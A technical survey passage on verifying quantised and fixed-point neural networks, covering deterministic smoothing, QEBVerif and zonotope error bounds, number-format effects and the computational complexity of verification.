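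In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) removed the sampling error for images. They quantise each pixel with a step of 2λ and a random offset instead of adding noise to it. If 2λ is greater than 1, at most one cell boundary s falls between 0 and 1. When one does, the network receives s/2 for pixel values up to s and (1 + s)/2 for values above s. When none does, the network receives 1/2 for every pixel value.

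Two images give the network different inputs only if the boundary falls between their values for at least one pixel. For a pixel that differs by δ, the probability of this is |δ|/(2λ). Summing these probabilities over all pixels shows that each class's average score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ) in the Manhattan distance. A gap of d between the two highest scores therefore gives a certified radius of dλ.

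This argument holds even if the boundaries of different pixels depend on each other, so Levine and Feizi give each pixel a fixed shift and vary only one number that all pixels share. For image levels k/255, they place every boundary halfway between two levels, which leaves only 2λ·255 possible values for the shared number. Running the network once for each value gives the exact average, with no failure probability.

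The shortcut of using the same random number for every value does not work with added uniform noise. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if the first of two values exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same random number to both values leaves their difference unchanged, so the score is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). The Manhattan distance between these inputs is 0.4, and the score changes by 1. With λ = 0.5, the theorem for independent noise would limit that change to 0.4.

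For the largest noise level tested on CIFAR-10, λ is about 6.06, so the exact average takes 3,091 runs, compared with 100,000 for an earlier method that added uniform noise. The time per image fell from 13.44 to 0.41 seconds, and the best certified accuracy at a Manhattan radius of 4 rose from 27.12% to 36.46%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher accuracies for Manhattan radii up to 3, but it uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, instead of exact enumeration.

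Because the boundaries lie halfway between image levels, a real-valued pixel gives the same result as the nearest level. The smoothed classifier is therefore an input-quantised network by construction. The network also receives one of only two fixed values for each boundary, so there are no digits for a rounding test to exploit.

The main limitation is that the certificate uses Manhattan distance, which adds up small changes across the whole image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level gives a Euclidean distance of only 0.22 but a Manhattan distance of 12.05. With λ = 6.06, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 6.06, so the certificate cannot rule out that this barely visible change alters the class.

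## Fixed-point networks: input rounding together with rounding inside the network

Most of the networks discussed so far have rounded inputs but ordinary 32-bit weights. An 8-bit chip also uses rounded weights, and it rounds and clamps the results of every layer. Let N̂ be the fixed-point network that runs on such a chip, with its outputs converted back to the scale of f. An engineer who has verified f needs to know how far N̂(q(x)) can be from f(x).

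### Two parts of the error

The difference splits into two parts:

N̂(q(x)) − f(x) = [N̂(q(x)) − f(q(x))] + [f(q(x)) − f(x)]

The first bracket compares two networks on the same grid point, so it contains only the error from rounding inside the network. The second compares f on two inputs, and the Lipschitz constant L bounds it by L·s/2, as before.

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, use a small example network:

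f(x₁, x₂) = 0.3·max(0, 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂) + 0.7·max(0, 0.8x₂ − 0.7x₁)

The fixed-point version of f stores inputs as multiples of 1/16, and weights and hidden values as multiples of 1/4, so the weights 1.2 and 0.3 become 1.25 and 0.25. For the input (0.6, 0.4), f returns 0.192. The quantiser changes this input to (0.625, 0.375), where f returns 0.2025. In the fixed-point network, the first hidden value is 0.6875, which rounds to 0.75, and the second is 0, so the output is 0.25·0.75 = 0.1875. Rounding inside the network therefore adds an error of −0.015, and rounding the input adds 0.0105. These errors partly cancel here, but a proof that bounds them separately has to add their largest possible sizes.

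If every score of N̂ is within E of the corresponding score of f, both networks predict the same class wherever f's margin exceeds 2E.

### Rounding the input box

Suppose a specification allows one input to range from 0.23 to 0.41, and the input format has four fractional bits. Multiplying the limits by 16 gives 3.68 and 6.56, which round to 4 and 7. The fixed-point network can therefore receive 4/16, 5/16, 6/16 or 7/16. The highest value, 0.4375, is outside the original range, but inputs from 0.40625 to 0.41 round up to it. Comparing the two networks only at grid points inside the original range would miss this value.

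Zhang and colleagues' program, QEBVerif, describes a region by a whole-number centre and radius, so the region always covers an odd number of grid points for each input. To include the four points from 4 to 7, QEBVerif has to check 3 to 7 or 4 to 8. The result is still valid but may be looser than necessary.

QEBVerif also gives the two networks slightly different inputs. In the example, when N̂ receives k/16, f receives k/15, so f's input is exactly 1 at the highest index, k = 15. At that index the two inputs differ by 1/16, twice the largest rounding error. With 8-bit images the fractions are k/256 and k/255. If f expects pixels scaled to k/255, this is the right comparison, and QEBVerif bounds the total error for stored images. For a sensor that can report values between the grid points, an engineer still has to add the change in f between the measurement and the input that QEBVerif gives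 f.

### Following the difference through the layers

The simplest way to bound the error is to calculate an output range for each network and subtract one range from the other. Suppose the index of the first input in the example can be 6 to 12 and that of the second 3 to 9. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of 0.108 to 0.416 for f and 0.0625 to 0.4375 for N̂. Subtracting the range of f from that of N̂ gives an error between −0.354 and 0.330. These bounds are too wide because they include cases where one network receives a low input and the other a high one.

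Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a range for the difference at every neuron. If a and w are a value and a weight in f, and ã and w̃ are their fixed-point counterparts, then

w̃·ã − w·a = w̃·(ã − a) + (w̃ − w)·a

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second comes from rounding the weight. QEBVerif adds these terms over all incoming connections, adds the difference between the biases, and allows half a step in either direction for rounding the sum. At the first hidden neuron, this gives a range of −0.194 to 0.133 for the difference. Rounding the sum accounts for 0.125 in each direction, which is most of the range.

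The neuron in f then applies a ReLU activation, while its fixed-point counterpart clamps the value between 0 and the largest number it can store. QEBVerif distinguishes 18 combinations of ranges. If both values always lie between 0 and the upper limit, the difference stays the same. If the ReLU always returns 0, the difference is the fixed-point value.

This analysis bounds the output error between −0.245 and 0.118, a range about half as wide as the one from subtraction. Running both networks on all 49 inputs gives actual errors from about −0.152 to 0.002, so the bound is still more than twice as wide as the actual range.

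Here too, the result depends on how ties are rounded. For the smaller region with indices 8 to 10 and 5 to 7, Zhang and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.067, or 0.044 if only the weights are rounded. At the indices (9, 5), the first hidden sum is exactly halfway between two stored values, and the 0.067 figure holds only if that sum is rounded up. On a chip that rounds ties to the even number, the error at that input would be 0.071.

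A second version of the analysis keeps each bound as a linear formula in the network's inputs, so that terms common to both networks can cancel. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an ACAS Xu network with five input points and five error limits from 0.05 to 0.4. The table shows in how many of these 25 cases each method proved the error limit for a radius of 3/256.

| Bits for weights and hidden values | Subtracting separate ranges | Difference analysis with intervals | Symbolic difference analysis |
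|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The symbolic version is far better than interval arithmetic with 8 or 10 bits but useless with 4. A likely reason is that interval arithmetic can round the two ends of a range exactly. With coarse steps, both ends often round to the same value, which removes the uncertainty, but the symbolic formulas still allow for a rounding error of up to half a step at every neuron. At a radius of 26/256, even the symbolic version proved only 5 of the 25 limits with 10 bits.

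The symbolic analysis has a greater advantage over subtraction on larger networks. For an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 8-bit values, the average error range was 226.1 wide with subtraction and 6.2 with the symbolic analysis.

For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues bound only the error in the score of the class that f predicts. A small error in that score does not prove that N̂ predicts the same class, because another class's score could rise. The guarantee needs a bound for every competing score as well.

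### An exact second stage, and the solver behind it

If the difference analysis cannot prove an error limit, QEBVerif encodes both networks as linear constraints in a mixed-integer problem, with integer variables for the rounded values and 0/1 variables for the states of the ReLUs and clamps. It then uses a solver to search for an input at which the absolute value of the output difference d is at least the limit. A linear constraint cannot contain an absolute value directly, so QEBVerif introduces η = max(0, d) and replaces |d| with 2η − d. It also adds the difference ranges from the first stage, which exclude no valid solution but help the solver rule out impossible combinations sooner.

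This stage makes the method sound and complete in theory, although Zhang and colleagues allowed each problem only an hour.

In practice, the result also depends on the solver's arithmetic. QEBVerif uses the solver Gurobi, which calculates in floating point and accepts values very close to 0 or 1 for a 0/1 variable. The constraints for η multiply such a variable by "an extremely large number". If that number were 10⁹ and the solver accepted 0.000001 as 0, the constraint would be too loose by 1,000. This could produce a false counterexample, which an engineer could detect by running both networks. A numerical error that made the solver miss a genuine counterexample would be more serious, because it would produce a false proof.

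Jia and Rinard demonstrated such a failure in practice by constructing adversarial inputs for the floating-point version of a network whose real-valued version a verifier had proved robust. Henzinger and colleagues cite this result as evidence against ignoring rounding errors in the network and in the verification algorithm. Jin and colleagues' attacks on networks that a mixed-integer solver had verified point to the same problem. Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's errors, but the real-valued network would still differ from the program that runs, a difference that Szász and colleagues stress.

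Fixed-point networks have the advantage that adding integers gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, so a verifier can reproduce the deployed calculation bit for bit without knowing the order of additions. This applies to N̂, but QEBVerif compares N̂ with f as a network over the real numbers, even if the engineer tested f in 32-bit floating point.

### Zonotopes for both networks

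Debbas and colleagues bound the total error in a single calculation. They enclose the values in each layer in a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and noise symbols that each range from −1 to 1. For example, x = 0.32 + 0.09·e₁ describes the interval from 0.23 to 0.41. Values that share a symbol vary together, so subtracting x from itself gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic would give −0.18 to 0.18.

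For the input above, f starts from 0.32 ± 0.09, while the fixed-point network starts from 0.34375 ± 0.09375, the interval between the rounded limits 0.25 and 0.4375. Because the two sets have separate noise symbols, the final bound covers every pair of an original input and a rounded one, even if the first does not round to the second. The bound therefore includes both parts of the error without needing a Lipschitz constant.

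But the bound also includes differences that cannot occur. If both networks returned their input unchanged, the bound would run from −0.16 to 0.2075, although rounding changes no input by more than 0.03125. Debbas and colleagues also gave the two networks shared input symbols, but the average error range hardly changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. In their tests, most of the excess width must therefore come from the approximations inside the layers.

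To approximate rounding, the method scales each hidden value so that its rounding step is 1. If the value's range crosses no rounding threshold, the rounded value is constant and adds no error. Otherwise the method replaces round(x) with x ± 1/2, a strip of height 1 that takes one new noise symbol. No straight strip can be narrower, because it must contain both sides of the jump of 1 at a threshold.

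Clamping would normally require a second approximation and another symbol. Debbas and colleagues instead fit one strip around the combined function. Suppose a hidden value ranges from −4 to 3 and the upper clamping limit is far away. Rounding first extends the range to −4.5 to 3.5, and the standard zonotope approximation of clamping at 0 then gives a total uncertainty of about ±1.20. The joint strip is

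y = 0.46x + 0.81 ± 1.04

which is narrower and needs only one new symbol. The method repeats this for every neuron, so it saves many symbols in a deep network.

A more precise version adds inequalities that keep each value between its lowest and highest possible rounded results. A linear programme then finds the smallest and largest errors that satisfy them. If solving it takes longer than two seconds, the analysis uses the plain zonotope bound instead.

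Debbas and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits around a single input point. The table gives average error widths over all outputs and average times. "Constrained" is the version with inequalities.

| Radius × 256 | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic | Constrained: time | QEBVerif: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 94 ms | 422 ms |
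| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 170 ms | 485 ms |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 413 ms | 611 ms |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 541 ms | 641 ms |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 691 ms | 660 ms |

On average, constrained zonotopes are tighter at the two smallest radii, and QEBVerif's symbolic analysis is tighter from 13/256 upwards. The plain zonotope took 3 milliseconds or less at every radius. The widths also differ greatly between formats. At a radius of 6/256 with 6 bits, they were 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif, but with 10 bits QEBVerif was slightly tighter, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

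The two methods bound different quantities. QEBVerif compares the networks only on matching inputs, while the zonotope bound also includes the effect of input rounding and covers many pairs of inputs that do not match. Because QEBVerif has the easier task, its wider bounds at small radii are more striking, and its tighter bounds at large radii are less so.

At a radius of 19/256, both zonotope widths vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so they hardly measure quantisation error. Even the narrowest average in the table, 1.4, is too wide to prove an error limit of ±0.4, the loosest that Zhang and colleagues tested on these networks. Individual networks may do better than the average, but these figures do not yet support a useful guarantee for an aircraft.

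### A result for one number format may fail for another

Each of these bounds applies to one number format. In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a proof for a coarse format need not hold for finer ones, and that a proof for real numbers need not hold for every format with enough bits.

One output in their example network halves its input, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies what remains by 1.5. After each multiplication, the fixed-point versions cut off any digits that do not fit. For an input of 1.5, the values are:

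| Fractional bits | After halving | After subtracting from 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The real-valued network also returns 0.375. If the class changes at 0.3, the versions with one and three fractional bits agree with the real-valued network, but the version with two does not. Adding a bit can therefore make a correct decision wrong.

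Giacobbe and colleagues point out that both proofs and counterexamples for the real-valued network can therefore fail for the fixed-point network. This can also happen when only the inputs are rounded.

They tested an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons at between 6 and 10 bits. Reluplex, which analyses the real-valued network, and a gradient-based attack on the fixed-point network both led to wrong conclusions, more often as the number of bits fell. The classifier also needed more bits for acceptable robustness than its accuracy suggested. For a network that predicts students' mathematics grades, they calculated the largest possible difference in predicted grade between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was already substantial, and it grew as the number of bits fell.

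The exact analysis used Boolector, an SMT solver that works directly on bits. Its performance depended heavily on how the long sums in each layer were written. Every case above 6 bits timed out when the sums were written as a chain of additions. With a balanced tree, which adds pairs of terms first and then pairs of sums, every case finished within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes.

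A developer may not know the final chip or number format during training. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the worst difference over all quantisations of the inputs, weights and activations up to a chosen maximum diameter. The bound does not depend on one rounding rule or number of bits, so within that diameter it holds despite the irregular behaviour that Giacobbe and colleagues found.

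The calculation is harder than for a fixed set of weights, because both numbers in each multiplication are now uncertain. If a weight of 2 and an activation of 3 can each change by up to 0.1 in either direction, their product can be anything from 5.51 to 6.51. Multiplying two unknowns makes this a bilinear optimisation problem, for which Dang and colleagues calculate provable bounds. They also use a faster interval method during training, so that the network learns to tolerate the whole family of quantisations.

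They report non-trivial guaranteed accuracy for several architectures on data including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and a significant improvement from the training method. Their guarantee concerns a finite dataset, whereas QEBVerif covers every grid point in a region around an input. Their guarantee must also allow for formats that manufacturers may never use, so a bound for the actual chip can be tighter. It might not cover a number format with too small a range, because saturation can change a value by more than the permitted diameter.

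### Whether finitely many values make verification easier

A fixed-point network can receive only finitely many inputs, but running it on all of them is feasible only for small grids like the one for aircraft. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-complete in general, even for networks whose weights are in a finite format.

Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). The puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements, or their negations, to be true. If t is the number of true entries in a clause, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. A final neuron returns 1 only if all n clauses hold:

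max(0, number of clauses that hold − (n − 1))

A verifier that can decide whether this output can reach 1 can therefore solve the puzzle. The construction uses only 0, 1/2 and whole numbers up to n as weights and biases, which a fixed-point format can store exactly if it has enough bits. The version for real-valued networks also includes neurons that rule out inputs between 0 and 1. An input quantiser that returns only 0 or 1 makes those neurons unnecessary, but there are still 2ⁿ combinations for n statements.

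Violations are simpler to confirm in the finite case. A program only has to run the fixed-point network on the proposed input and check whether the output violates the specification. It does not need the pattern of ReLU states or the linear programme that the proof for real-valued networks uses.

Henzinger and colleagues had earlier proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which looked like a more pessimistic result. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that some of those problems are harder than anything in NP.

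The proof uses logical formulas with "for every" and "there exists", and stores a whole truth table in a single number. For example, a formula might state that for every a there is a b different from a. The network outputs the constant 01, whose digits are the two possible values of a. An input of 10 represents the choice b = 1 when a = 0 and b = 0 when a = 1. A specification can then compare the two numbers digit by digit to check that a and b differ in both cases.

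With 30 "for every" variables, the numbers need 2³⁰ digits, which is more than a billion. The problem statement can specify this length with a binary number of only 31 digits, so a short statement leads to an enormous calculation.

Alsmann and colleagues separate the conditions behind this result:

| Network | Linear specification | Specification about individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
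| Exact weights, with the fixed-point length given as a binary number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Henzinger and colleagues write that the additional hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks", because the specifications alone are only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specification language, but their table suggests that both explanations are incomplete, because the complexity rises only when specifications about individual bits are combined with a separately given length. Such specifications do not raise it when the weights are already in the finite format, and giving the length separately does not raise it for linear specifications.

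The entry for exact weights and linear specifications is the least certain, because its proof that a short counterexample exists relies on a theorem about exact linear programmes and does not address counterexamples that arise only from rounding. This gap does not affect networks already stored in a finite format, where the proof only involves running the network.

The PSPACE result matters little in practice for an 8-bit chip, because the number format is fixed and short. Typical specifications, such as a score staying below a limit, are also linear, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language is stronger than such uses require. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. However, two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time to solve in practice, and rounding turns the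 linear pieces that fast solvers rely on into many small steps.

Henzinger and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence on speed. They took a 6-bit MNIST network with about 52,650 parameters and calculated a range for every neuron before calling the solver. If a neuron's range excluded a clamping limit, they removed that case from the formula. They also used fewer bits for values with small ranges and reused repeated multiplications. With all three changes, the solver settled 318 of 391 robustness problems. When they left the impossible clamping cases in, it settled only 88. At the largest attack radius, they solved 54 of 97 problems, compared with one for the earlier encoding with the same SAT solver. The gain came mainly from bounding the neurons first, as verifiers for real-valued networks do, and much less from the small number of bits.
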